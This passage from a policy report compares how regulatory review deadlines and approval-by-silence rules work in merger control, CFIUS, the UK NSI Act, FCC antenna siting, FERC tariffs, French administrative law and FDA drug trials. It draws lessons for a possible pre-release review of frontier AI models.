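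An amendment that took effect in August 2022 lets the regulator pause the clock when a company fails to supply required documents, when important new facts need checking, or when proposed conditions need further assessment and the companies agree. All three grounds are reasonable, but the first two give considerable discretion to a regulator that wants to delay.

The American chipmaker Qualcomm agreed in October 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch competitor, in a deal later worth about $44 billion. By 2018 it had every approval it needed except China's. It withdrew and refiled its Chinese application that April, but abandoned the purchase in July when the deadline in its contract with NXP passed. Qualcomm paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

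Intel's attempt to buy the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor for $5.4 billion ended in much the same way. The companies signed the deal in February 2022 and abandoned it in August 2023, and Intel paid a $353 million fee. Intel said it could not obtain the necessary approvals in time. Its announcement did not name China, but press reports said the missing approval was China's.

Both deals ended without Chinese approval and without a published Chinese decision to prohibit them. The political motive is mostly inferred from timing. The United States and China were imposing tariffs on each other in the summer of 2018, and Washington tightened its controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, while Intel was waiting for approval. China's commerce ministry denied that the Qualcomm case was related to the trade dispute.

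The best evidence of political involvement came after the Qualcomm deal had collapsed. According to the White House, President Xi told President Trump in December 2018 that he was open to approving the deal if it came before him again. This suggests that the decision could be made at the highest political level, but it is one government's account of a private conversation, and it doesn't prove that China withheld approval in July for political reasons. The case for a political motive is weaker for Intel because it rests on the timing and China's general interest in retaliating.

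A regulator can also be accused of going too fast for political reasons. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* describes unproven allegations of improper influence over the Justice Department's decision to clear the merger of the American estate agencies Compass and Anywhere without a second request. The Wall Street Journal reported that the head of the Antitrust Division wanted an in-depth investigation and that Compass appealed to more senior officials.

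In the Chinese cases, the regulator didn't need to refuse the deals, because delaying them past the companies' own deadline was enough. An AI developer that has reserved chips for a training run could be in a similar position, since it may lose the reservation if the review is paused for long enough.

### The start gives way first

Merger reviews usually run longer because the clock can't start or resume until the regulator has complete information, rather than because the number of days in the law changes. In Europe, much of the delay comes before notification, while in the United States it can come between the second request and substantial compliance. China's regulator can also pause the clock when documents are missing.

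The Justice Department's latest attempt to speed up merger review has the same weakness. Under the process it announced in July 2026, companies can first hand over the evidence most likely to decide the case, and the department then has 35 days to say whether it will close the investigation, narrow it or continue in full. But Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* notes that the 35 days begin only after both companies have finished handing over this first batch. The process sets no deadline for negotiating what goes into the batch or for producing it.

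Some delay of this kind is legitimate, because a reviewer can't assess evidence it doesn't have, and a company could otherwise withhold documents until the deadline passed. The existing rules partly protect against abuse, for example by requiring prompt notice of a deficient filing, allowing only one second request, or requiring a formal decision before a pause. A law that promised an AI developer an answer in 60 days would need similar limits on what the reviewer could demand before the 60 days began.

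## CFIUS: a timed national security review that ends with the President

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Its members are seven government departments and two White House offices, and the Treasury chairs it. CFIUS sends the cases it can't resolve to the President, who has 15 days to decide. American agencies that review mergers have to go to court to block a deal.

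### From a short form to the President

Most filings are voluntary. Filing is mandatory only for certain investments, mainly those in critical technologies or by buyers in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. Companies can submit a short declaration or a full notice. The time limits below are in calendar days.

| Stage | Limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, a review that CFIUS starts itself, or a reply that it cannot conclude |
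| Review of a full notice | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days | Clearance, sometimes with conditions, or referral to the President |
| Extension of the investigation | 15 days, once | More time in extraordinary circumstances |
| President's decision | 15 days | The President allows, suspends or prohibits the deal |

A full notice can take up to 120 days. Congress lengthened the first review from 30 to 45 days in 2018, according to the amendment notes on CounselStack.

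Under *Beginning of 45-day review period*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the count starts only once CFIUS staff have found the notice complete, confirmed the fee and sent the notice to all members. Merger reviews tend to lose time before the count starts, but the law gives CFIUS ten business days to comment on a draft notice if the companies accept that it has jurisdiction. In 2025 CFIUS took an average of 5.4 business days to comment on a draft and another 3.4 to accept a formal notice, according to its annual report to Congress.

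On day 30, CFIUS may respond to a declaration by saying it is "unable to conclude action", which meets the deadline without deciding anything. The companies can then file a full notice and start again, or complete the deal without clearance. CFIUS gave this response to 32 of 94 declarations in 2019 and 11 of 140 in 2025.

### What forces an answer

CFIUS must send a case to the President if it recommends blocking the deal, if it wants him to decide, or if its members can't agree on a recommendation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Completion or termination of investigation and report* sets out the last condition, which prevents a divided committee from keeping the case. Unresolved export licensing disputes also go to the President, but he has no deadline for deciding them. In a CFIUS case, he has 15 days from the end of the investigation or the referral, whichever comes first, according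 to the statute notes on CustomsMobile. He must also announce his decision publicly.

The head or deputy head of a lead agency must also sign any request for the committee's 15-day extension and describe the extraordinary circumstances in detail, according to the rule posted on CustomsMobile. Eight notices received an extension in 2025.

Of the 2,263 notices companies filed between 2016 and 2025, 1,261 led to investigations and only nine to presidential decisions. Companies that expect a referral to the President often withdraw and abandon the deal to avoid a public refusal. Many more cases therefore end because companies expect a referral than because a President decides them, though it's hard to know how many of the abandoned deals a President would have allowed.

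The statute requires the President to decide within 15 days but doesn't specify the companies' legal position if he misses the deadline.

### What a clearance is worth

A CFIUS clearance gives a company a "safe harbor," meaning neither the committee nor the President will review the deal again except in specific circumstances, such as a material misstatement or a material breach of conditions. This is much stronger protection than a company gets when an American merger waiting period ends, because the government can still sue after that.

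If a company doesn't get clearance, CFIUS can call in its deal at any time, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. The committee can open a review on its own initiative, even after the purchase is complete, as the court explained in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014, reproduced by FindLaw). Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon without filing first, and President Obama ordered it to sell them.

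A buyer's protection comes from CFIUS's decision to conclude its action, which a Treasury official must communicate in writing. No rule treats a missed deadline as that decision, so silence is of little use to the buyer. A buyer about to spend billions would usually prefer a late approval to no answer by the deadline, which helps explain why companies so often give CFIUS more time than the law does.

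### How the clock ran in 2025

CFIUS reviewed 207 notices in 2025 and investigated 114 of them. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51, which restarted the review period, as some merger applicants do. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven over security concerns and three for commercial reasons.

Of the 61 withdrawals, 58 came during an investigation, so about half of all investigations ended with a withdrawal. In most cases CFIUS had told the companies that it saw a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider its conditions. CFIUS has to approve each withdrawal, so both sides must want the extra time.

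The longer first review did not solve this problem. In 2019, the first full year after the change, companies withdrew during about 27 per cent of investigations. The figure reached 55 per cent in 2021 and was 51 per cent in 2025. The mix of cases may have changed, so the extra 15 days may still have helped, but negotiations over conditions evidently still don't fit within 90 days.

CFIUS cleared 15 notices with agreements to reduce security risks, for example by restricting access to technology or requiring government-approved directors. It imposed conditions in 12 per cent of cases, counting temporary measures and conditions on abandoned deals. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that this share was the same as a year earlier, while parties abandoned more deals.

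Notices that closed in the first stage took a median of 45 days, and those that closed after an investigation took 91, so the typical case took all the time available. (A limit that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day.) These medians probably understate how long difficult deals take, because CFIUS counts a refiled notice as a new one.

They also leave out the days when Congress has failed to fund the agencies, which by law stop the CFIUS clock. The shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 stopped it for 43 days. Two shorter or narrower lapses followed in early 2026, including one from 14 February to 30 April that affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security. CFIUS puts the total at more than 120 days, as long as the entire statutory process. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that the shutdown also contributed to the year's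 rise in refilings and extensions.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel, by date

In December 2023 the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel, based in Pittsburgh, for $14.9 billion including debt. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, and Pennsylvania was a swing state in the 2024 presidential election. U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel's *Petition for Review* (2025), filed in their lawsuit against the government, gives the fullest chronology. It is useful for dates and correspondence, but its account of the officials' motives is the companies' own.

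The companies filed their notice on 11 March 2024. Three days later, President Biden said publicly that it was "vital" for U.S. Steel to remain domestically owned and operated. CFIUS had not yet accepted the notice, so the first 45 days had not begun.

The review period began on 26 March, and CFIUS opened an investigation on 9 May. The companies then withdrew and refiled, which moved the deadline to 23 September. On 23 August they asked to refile again, but CFIUS did not respond for more than three weeks.

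On 31 August, the Saturday of a holiday weekend, CFIUS sent the companies a 17-page letter. According to the companies, this was the first time it had identified any security concerns, five months after accepting the case. Its main concern was that Nippon Steel might reduce steel production in the United States. The companies had one business day to reply, instead of the customary three, and sent back 100 pages.

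CFIUS allowed the second refiling on 17 September, after press reports that Biden was about to block the deal. The new period ran from 24 September to 23 December. This put the deadline after the election, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Timeline of Nippon Steel Acquiring U.S. Steel*.

The companies submitted several versions of a security agreement that autumn. They say CFIUS staff told them that the staff's political superiors had not authorized any comment on it. On 23 December the committee referred the case to the President because its members could not agree whether the proposed measures were sufficient. The companies believed about two-thirds of the agencies, including the Departments of Defense, State and the Treasury, had found the measures adequate.

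Biden had until 7 January 2025, two weeks before he left office, to decide on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel (Miller, *USS confirms split CFIUS decision on Nippon deal*, 2024). He prohibited it on 3 January. His order cited "credible evidence" that Nippon Steel might act in a way that threatened national security (Cleary Gottlieb, *President Biden Issues Order Blocking the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel*, 2025). The law firm Freshfields thought Biden had not offered compelling evidence (*Nippon Steel's Bid for U.S. Steel Blocked under National Security Law*, 2025).

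The order gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal. They sued on 6 January, and CFIUS extended that deadline to 18 June, as Abdelhady describes in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*. CFIUS presumably chose that date because the merger agreement required the companies to complete the purchase by then.

President Trump had opposed the deal as a candidate, but in April he ordered CFIUS to review it again and report within 45 days. On 13 June he allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. They promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and gave the government a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or transferring production abroad. The purchase closed on 18 June 2025, almost 15 months after CFIUS had accepted the first notice.

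### What the deadlines changed

The deadlines strongly affected the timing of the decision. Without the second refiling, CFIUS would have had to finish by 23 September, and the President would have had to decide by about 8 October, four weeks before the election. The companies had good reason to prefer a decision after the election, when the union's support would matter less, and the government may well have welcomed the delay too.

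The deadlines also made it hard to leave the case to the next administration. Once the final investigation ended without agreement, the President had to make a public decision under his own name, which the Chinese regulator in the Qualcomm case never had to do.

But the deadlines seem to have had little influence on the outcome. Biden took his position before the review started and repeated it during the review. The committee could not agree on what to advise him, and his successor reached the opposite result within six months.

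On a more charitable reading, the refusal produced better terms. Nippon Steel had promised at least $2.7 billion of investment before the prohibition, and the golden share gave the government more direct control than the earlier proposals. But if CFIUS staff could not discuss terms in the autumn, as the companies claim, nobody had tested whether similar terms were available without a prohibition. The January order also required the companies to abandon the deal permanently, which suggests it was not meant to open a negotiation.

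The case also showed that a later President may be able to reopen a prohibition, whereas a clearance normally protects the buyer from later Presidents. Before the reversal, Mondaq's *Can You Ever Come Back from a Presidential Block* found no express rule against reconsidering a different version of a blocked deal, though apparently no company had ever tried it.

### Britain's working days

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act gives the decision to a minister from the start. Once officials accept a notification, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. The assessment can take up to 30 more working days, then another 45 if the government needs them, and longer if the buyer agrees.

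The UK government met the first deadline for every accepted notification in the year to March 2026, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). It called deals in for full assessment on about day 29 or 30, so it too used nearly all of its time. Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* reports that only 54 of the 1,220 notified deals reviewed went to a full assessment, and that the government took an average of 24 more working days to clear the ones it approved.

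The headline figures omit some of the waiting. Officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a notification, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Requests for information pause the clock, and Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025/26 Annual Report Published* reports that the government is using them more often. For cases that needed remedies, the median time from call-in rose from 53 working days in 2023–24 to 100 the following year, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual*. Very few cases need remedies, though, with only nine final orders in 2025–26, so one or two slow ones can move the median considerably.

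Britain may soon review fewer AI deals. Goodwin notes that proposed reforms would narrow the compulsory notification rules for AI but widen them for data centres.

### Secrecy, extra time and reasons

Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed explanation could reveal what intelligence agencies know about a buyer, or show a hostile government which weakness to exploit. Confidentiality also helps applicants, because CFIUS normally can't disclose the information they submit or even the fact that they have filed. The British government doesn't have to publish anything about an individual deal until it issues a final order, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022).

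There is also a case for flexible deadlines. Most of the companies that withdrew in 2025 were considering conditions that might save their deals. Without more time, CFIUS might have had to refer or prohibit some deals it could otherwise have cleared. A rigid 90-day limit would help an applicant whose file nobody is reviewing, but it could hurt one who is close to an agreement.

Neither argument justifies waiting five months to tell an applicant what the concerns are. A company can't fix a problem that nobody has described, and it can't easily tell whether refiling will give it time to negotiate or only postpone a refusal. In *Ralls*, the court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. The chance to respond during the review is especially important because the statute largely prevents courts from reviewing the President's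 own decision.

The August letter to Nippon Steel suggests that CFIUS could have done this earlier. The committee's central concern was a possible fall in American steel output, which it explained in 17 unclassified pages. It may have had other, classified concerns, but the main one did not depend on a secret source, and the companies could have debated it in May as easily as in September.

A separate deadline for CFIUS to give its reasons would probably help applicants more than a shorter deadline for its decision. For example, the rules could require CFIUS to give the applicant an unclassified statement of its concerns when it opens an investigation, which would leave 45 days to discuss them. CFIUS could still withhold intelligence and ask for more time. This wouldn't have changed Biden's mind about U.S. Steel, but it would help the much larger number of applicants whose cases never reach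 a President. Anthropic says the Commerce Department gave it even less explanation when it restricted the company's models in June 2026.

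## Permits granted by silence: telecoms, energy and general administrative law

Some ordinary permits are granted automatically when the reviewer misses a deadline, unlike CFIUS clearance. American phone companies can alter an existing mast if the local authority doesn't answer in time, and electricity companies can put new tariffs into force if their regulator doesn't act. In France, silence means acceptance for about 1,200 procedures. These cases show how reviewers and applicants behave when silence has legal consequences, though most of the decisions are far less dangerous than releasing a frontier model.

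### Two 60-day limits for antennas

American phone companies need permission from a city or county to put up masts and antennas. Federal law requires local governments to answer "within a reasonable period of time" and lets a company sue if they don't. In 2009 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) turned this phrase into fixed deadlines, known as shot clocks, of 90 days for equipment added to an existing structure and 150 days for anything else.

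The city of Arlington, Texas, argued that the FCC had no authority to do this. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even on the extent of the agency's own powers. The deadlines survived. (The Court abandoned this kind of deference in 2024, so new FCC deadlines may be harder to defend.)

If a city missed one of the 2009 deadlines, its delay was only presumed to be unreasonable. A company that had waited 150 days still had no permit and had to sue, and the city could then explain why it needed longer.

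The FCC adopted a stronger rule in 2014 for changes to existing sites. Congress had already barred local governments from refusing changes that didn't substantially alter a mast's dimensions. The FCC gave local governments 60 days to answer such a request, after which it counts as granted. The grant takes effect when the applicant tells the local government in writing that time has run out, and the local government can challenge the grant in court.

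In 2018 the FCC set deadlines for local governments to decide applications for small cells, whose antennas it describes as often no larger than a small backpack. Local governments have 60 days if the antenna goes on an existing structure and 90 if it needs a new one. But missing a deadline only creates a presumption that the local government is unlawfully prohibiting service (Arnold & Porter, 2018), so the company may still have to go to court.

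Mobile carriers wanted deemed approval for small cells too, and challenged the FCC's refusal to adopt it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their challenge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Ninth Circuit Upholds FCC's 2018 Small Cell, Local Moratoria, and One-Touch Make-Ready* (2020). The court also rejected the cities' complaint that the deadlines were too short, noting that the deadlines "only create presumptions".

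Suppose a carrier files two requests with a city on 1 March, one to swap antennas on an existing mast and the other to fix a small cell to a lamp post. The city has 60 days for each and answers neither. On 1 May the carrier can write to the city about the mast and start work, and the city must sue to stop the work. The carrier can't build on the lamp post until it sues and wins or the city approves the request.

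A carrier would probably prefer a 90-day limit that ends in deemed approval to a 60-day limit that ends in a right to sue, especially if one antenna is worth less than a lawsuit would cost. The rule for a missed deadline determines who has to go to court and who bears the losses while waiting for a judgment.

### Attempts to extend deemed approval

In September 2025 the FCC reopened the question of whether a request should count as granted when a local government misses a deadline, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Proposes Faster Path for 5G Towers, Less Bureaucratic Snags*. It is also considering shorter deadlines and extending the small-cell rules to larger towers. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026) reported in August that the FCC was aiming for new rules to take effect on 2 November 2026.

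A separate FCC proposal, from June 2026, covers cables. Local governments would have 120 days to decide on a permit, after which a company could challenge the delay at the FCC. *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting* (Neenan, 2026) reports that trade groups asked for 45 to 90 days in most cases, and that one argued another 30 days could make a company miss the construction season. But a dispute at the FCC could easily take longer than the time a shorter limit would save.

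A House bill, the American Broadband Deployment Act, would go further by treating missed deadlines as approval. It passed in committee by 26 votes to 24 in December 2025, then stalled under pressure from local governments. Critics objected to letting construction start after a missed deadline (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill*, 2026). The bill's sponsor conceded in December 2026 that it would not pass in that Congress (Neenan, *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill*, 2026).

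| Rule or proposal | Days | What happens if the local government stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| FCC limits of 2009 | 90 or 150 | The company may sue |
| Changes to existing masts, 2014 | 60 | The request counts as granted, and the local government may sue |
| Small cells, 2018 | 60 or 90 | The company may sue, with a stronger presumption on its side |
| FCC proposal for cables, 2026 | 120 | The company may complain to the FCC |
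| House bill | 60 to 150 | The request counts as granted |

### A one-year limit on the Klamath River

Under the Clean Water Act, a company that wants a federal licence for a hydroelectric dam must first ask the state to certify that the project meets water-quality requirements. A state that doesn't act within a reasonable time, and at most one year, loses its right to insist on certification. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) still has to decide whether to grant the licence, but it can do so without the certification. Similarly, a US department that doesn't object to an export licence within 30 days loses its chance to object.

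The power company PacifiCorp owned dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. The D.C. Circuit's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019) describes how PacifiCorp and the two states avoided the one-year limit. PacifiCorp first requested certification in 2006. Each year it sent the states a one-page letter that withdrew the request and resubmitted it unchanged. A 2010 settlement explicitly required this while the parties worked on a plan to remove some of the dams.

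PacifiCorp's licence expired in 2006, but the company could keep running the dams on annual interim licences, even though they did not meet modern environmental standards. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the settlement. In 2012 it asked FERC to rule that the states had lost their power to decide on certification. FERC refused because it treated each resubmission as a new request with its own one-year review period.

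The tribe won in court. The judges found that PacifiCorp had never made a new request, and they called the states' conduct "deliberate and contractual idleness". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2019, according to Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*.

The ruling left open what happens if an applicant submits a genuinely different request. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to extend the ruling to cases in which California had merely gone along with applicants' decisions to refile. States therefore lose their power if they agree to keep restarting the review period, but not necessarily if an applicant restarts it alone.

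In merger and CFIUS reviews, applicants may withdraw and refile with the reviewer's cooperation. The Klamath case was different because the one-year limit also protected FERC's control over its own licensing, and the delay was harming outsiders such as the tribe. An applicant can reasonably give up a deadline that protects only itself. Giving up a deadline is harder to justify when the activity under review continues in the meantime, as it did at the dams and could with an AI model that a company already uses internally.

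### How a tied vote approved PJM's rule

Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, an American electricity company can change its rates or market rules by giving FERC 60 days' notice, and the change takes effect unless FERC acts. Another section lets FERC order changes to existing rates, but it must first find those rates unjust or unreasonable.

PJM manages the electricity grid for about 50 million people in the eastern United States. It runs auctions that pay power plants for a promise to supply electricity three years later. In 2019 FERC voted 2–1 to make PJM apply a minimum price to bids from a wide range of plants that received state subsidies. This made it harder for subsidised nuclear and renewable plants to win. On 30 July 2021 PJM proposed to apply the minimum price much more narrowly.

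FERC had four commissioners at the time, and they split two to two. According to FERC's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021), the 60 days ended on 28 September without a decision, and PJM's rule took effect the next day. The Southeast Energy Exchange Market went ahead the same way after another tied vote, RTO Insider reported.

With four commissioners, a majority needs three votes. PJM would have needed three supporters under affirmative approval, but two were enough under section 205 because its opponents needed three votes to stop the rule. In a deadlock, the applicant can go ahead under deemed approval, while nothing changes under affirmative approval or deemed refusal. The same applies to a committee of states.

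The default also makes vacancies politically important. Bracewell (2023) points out that FERC's fifth seat may stay vacant for longer than in the past, which makes ties more likely, and that the chair has no casting vote. Section 205 lets a filing take effect even if FERC has too few members to vote. Delaying an appointment can therefore help an applicant without anyone deciding that the proposal is good.

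PJM's rule was approved because FERC didn't act on it, and the rule's opponents asked FERC to reconsider. The law treats such a request as refused if FERC doesn't act within 30 days, and theirs was refused this way on 29 November 2021.

The risk is tolerable for electricity tariffs because a later majority can order a change. If an AI regulator's board split evenly on publishing a model's weights and the release went ahead by default, a majority formed a month later could do very little to reverse it.

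### France's rule and its exceptions

From 1864, silence from the French administration generally meant refusal. A law of 12 November 2013 reversed this, so that a request counts as accepted if the administration doesn't answer within two months. The new rule applied to the state from November 2014, and to local authorities and social security bodies a year later.

*Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013* (Portelli and Sueur, 2015) evaluated the reform for the French Senate eight months after it took effect for the state. Silence meant acceptance for 1,200 state procedures, up from 400 before the reform. But it still meant refusal for 2,400, so the exceptions outnumbered the procedures that followed the rule. Citizens had to look through 42 decrees to find the exceptions.

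About 1,800 of the exceptions protect national security, public order, civil liberties or France's international commitments. Asylum seekers and gun dealers, for example, still need explicit approval. The other 600 are based on the nature of the decision or "good administration", which Portelli called vague. A dangerous AI system would presumably fall under the security or public order exceptions, and approving hazardous activities by silence raises separate problems.

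The French rules sometimes treat renewals differently from first applications. Silence means refusal when the operator of a vehicle scrapyard first applies, but acceptance when it applies to renew. This makes sense if the authority already knows the operator from the first review. An AI law could distinguish similarly between a new model and a minor update, but it would need a definition of "minor".

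The system was confusing for citizens. When a parent asks to enrol a child in a school outside the local district, silence means acceptance after three months, but when the same child later applies for student housing, silence means refusal after eight months. An applicant also has to ask the administration for a certificate to prove that its silence meant acceptance.

The period for deemed refusal began when any authority received the request, but the period for deemed approval began only when the authority responsible for it did. A small town hall might not know where to forward a request and faced no penalty for failing to forward it. Sueur suggested using the earlier date for both periods. Another senator, Pierre-Yves Collombat, complained that the reform was supposed to simplify matters but had complicated them.

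### Faster answers or quicker refusals?

Portelli and Sueur say that the French reform encourages faster answers, because officials want to avoid approving something by accident. This is plausible, but they give no figures on response times and don't say whether officials refused more requests than before.

Deadlines have worked less well for American dams. When FERC filed its arguments in the Klamath case, 27 of the 43 licence applications before it were waiting for a state's certification, and four of those had been pending for more than ten years. A state that missed the one-year limit was supposed to lose its power over certification. That limit applied throughout, but it had little effect while FERC accepted refiled requests as new ones.

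In telecoms, most of the evidence comes from groups with an interest in the result. The trade group USTelecom, which wants stricter deadlines, said one national provider received the "vast majority" of its permits within 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting* (2026). A group of cities argued that the industry had documented few serious delays relative to the number of local governments in the country. If both are right, the delays are concentrated in a minority of places. Deemed approval would have the most effect there, but those places may also have too few staff to review applications properly.

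A reviewer who is running out of time can refuse a request to avoid missing the deadline. Another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, suggested in 2018 that a state that couldn't finish within a year could deny certification "without prejudice", which lets the applicant apply again. The D.C. Circuit mentioned this option in the Klamath case without ruling on it. For the applicant, the result is much like withdrawing and refiling, except that the applicant can appeal the refusal. States have a clear incentive to refuse in this way, but these rulings don't show how often they do it.

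Reviewers can also declare an application incomplete. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Takes Latest Action to Promote Deployment of Wireless Services and Facilities* (2018), the FCC let local governments restart the small-cell clock by giving written notice of a material deficiency within ten days. Suppose a carrier files on 1 June, receives such a notice on 11 June and completes its application on 1 July. The 60-day review period then ends on 30 August, 90 days after the first filing.

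The FCC's 2025 proposal would allow 30 days for these notices. A careful reviewer may need that long to read a complicated file, but a reviewer who wants to stall could wait until day 30 to request one missing page. The 2014 rule for existing masts limits this tactic, since reviewers can't use a second notice to request documents they left out of the first. A similar limit would be useful for AI, though a regulator may discover during testing that it needs something it hadn't thought to request.

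A reviewer that loses its power to object when it misses a deadline has a stronger reason to answer on time, but also a stronger reason to refuse or to question whether the file is complete. Europe's merger rules similarly move much of the delay to the period before filing.

### What happens to everyone else

Neighbours and competitors may also want to challenge an approval, usually by attacking the reasons for it, but an approval by silence comes with none. It also has no conditions unless the law supplies them, because the applicant receives whatever it asked for. Someone who lives near a dam may care more about its operating conditions than about whether it gets a licence.

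In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), the consumer group Public Citizen asked the D.C. Circuit to review disputed electricity rates that had taken effect after FERC's commissioners tied. The court held that it had no power to review the rates because FERC had not issued an order. The judges said that any unfairness came from the statute and that only Congress could correct it.

In 2018, Congress changed the law so that if a filing takes effect because FERC is tied or lacks enough members to vote, this counts as an order accepting the filing, and opponents can appeal. Each commissioner must also publish a written explanation of their views. In the PJM case, the two supporters wrote a joint statement and the two opponents wrote separate ones.

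A group of power producers then challenged PJM's rule. In December 2023 the Third Circuit, another appeals court, held that it could review the rule and upheld it. The court applied the same standard it would have used if a majority had voted for the rule, according to Day Pitney's *Third Circuit Decision on Judicial Review of Constructively Approved Tariff Revisions* (2023).

Third parties can challenge a deemed approval if the law gives them that right. A challenge is easier after a tied vote, when the members have studied the proposal and can explain their disagreement. If nobody has read the file, there is no reasoning to publish, and a court would have little to examine except the applicant's documents and any objections to them.

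French law has another safeguard. If an explicit approval would have to be published for the benefit of third parties, the administration must publish the request and the date on which silence will count as acceptance, so that people can object before then. The executive order on frontier models requires no such notice, so outsiders may not know that a review has begun.

A review with no effective deadline also harms third parties. The Hoopa Valley Tribe was not a party to the settlement that put the states' review on hold, and the one-year limit gave it a way to challenge the delay.

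## Approval by silence for risky research: drug trials and new chemicals

An American company may give an untested drug to people if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not object within 30 days. Until 2016, a company could also start making a new industrial chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not act within 90 days. Both activities can kill people, whereas adding an antenna to an existing mast is unlikely to. Congress has kept the rule for drug trials but abolished it for chemicals. China adopted its own version of the drug rule in 2018.

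### Thirty days before the first dose

The company or institution responsible for a drug trial, called the sponsor, must file an investigational new drug application (IND). Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already running.

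The FDA needs specific grounds to put a trial on hold. For a first trial in humans, the main grounds are that the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, that the investigators aren't qualified, that the information given to them about the drug is misleading or incomplete, or that the application contains too little information to assess the risks. The FDA can't impose a hold just because it has run out of time. But a reviewer in a hurry can sometimes rely on the last ground, because it is easier to find that information is missing than that a drug is dangerous.

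The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, with a brief explanation, and then has up to 30 days to send its reasons in writing. When it was drafting these rules, one commenter wanted most holds to take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The agency explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it had designed the procedure for reviewers who have little time to decide. A hold that took months to take effect would do little to stop a trial that could start on day 30.

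The 30 days include weekends and holidays. If the last day falls on a weekend, reviewers of biological products are to contact the sponsor on the Friday before, under an FDA staff procedure.

Silence isn't enough to approve emergency research involving patients who can't give informed consent, for example because they are unconscious. The FDA must answer these applications within 30 days too, but the sponsor can't begin without written authorisation. So the same rules require explicit approval where the people at risk can't protect themselves by refusing to take part.

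### Getting a hold lifted

Once the FDA has imposed a hold, the sponsor has to correct the problems and send a complete response. The agency must then reply in writing within 30 days, with reasons. If it misses that deadline, its silence does not count as approval, and the hold continues. The duty to reply dates from 1998, when the FDA amended its rules to carry out an instruction from Congress.

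Suppose a sponsor files on 1 March and hears nothing. It can give the first dose on 31 March. If the FDA instead telephones on 29 March to impose a hold, and the sponsor sends a complete response on 1 June, the FDA must answer by 1 July. If the FDA misses that deadline, the sponsor still can't treat its silence as permission.

This seems a sensible way to divide the risk. A sponsor shouldn't have to wait indefinitely for a review when nobody has identified a problem with its trial. Once a reviewer has found a problem and imposed a hold, a missed deadline doesn't resolve it. The weakness is that a sponsor whose response goes unanswered has few good options. It can ask the agency to reconsider, but if all its trials stay on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive.

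Companies can sue over clinical holds but rarely do. The biotech company Regenxbio sued in November 2019 over holds on its gene therapy for eye disease, claiming the FDA had given no warning or reasoned explanation. According to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), the agency removed the hold two months later.

### What silence permits at each phase

Silence on day 30 permits only the trials described in the application. Drug developers normally test a new drug in three phases, although these can overlap. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly measures side effects and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients, and Phase 3 can involve several thousand.

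The FDA's review also broadens as trials grow. In phase 1 it concentrates on safety. In phases 2 and 3 the agency can also impose a hold if a trial's design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives. By then it has results from earlier participants as well as animal tests and the sponsor's predictions.

A sponsor doesn't face a new 30-day wait for each phase. A single application can cover more than one phase, and the sponsor can add a new trial to an existing application without waiting again. Each trial does need approval from an institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research at a hospital or university. The committee's silence doesn't count as approval, so even a first trial that starts without a response from the FDA has been explicitly approved once.

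A sponsor also can't sell the drug commercially while it is still investigational. Commercial sale requires final approval, which has its own deadlines, but the drug isn't approved automatically if the regulator misses them.

### How often the FDA objects

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 per cent, on hold within the first 30 days. The most common reason was problems with how the drug was made. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

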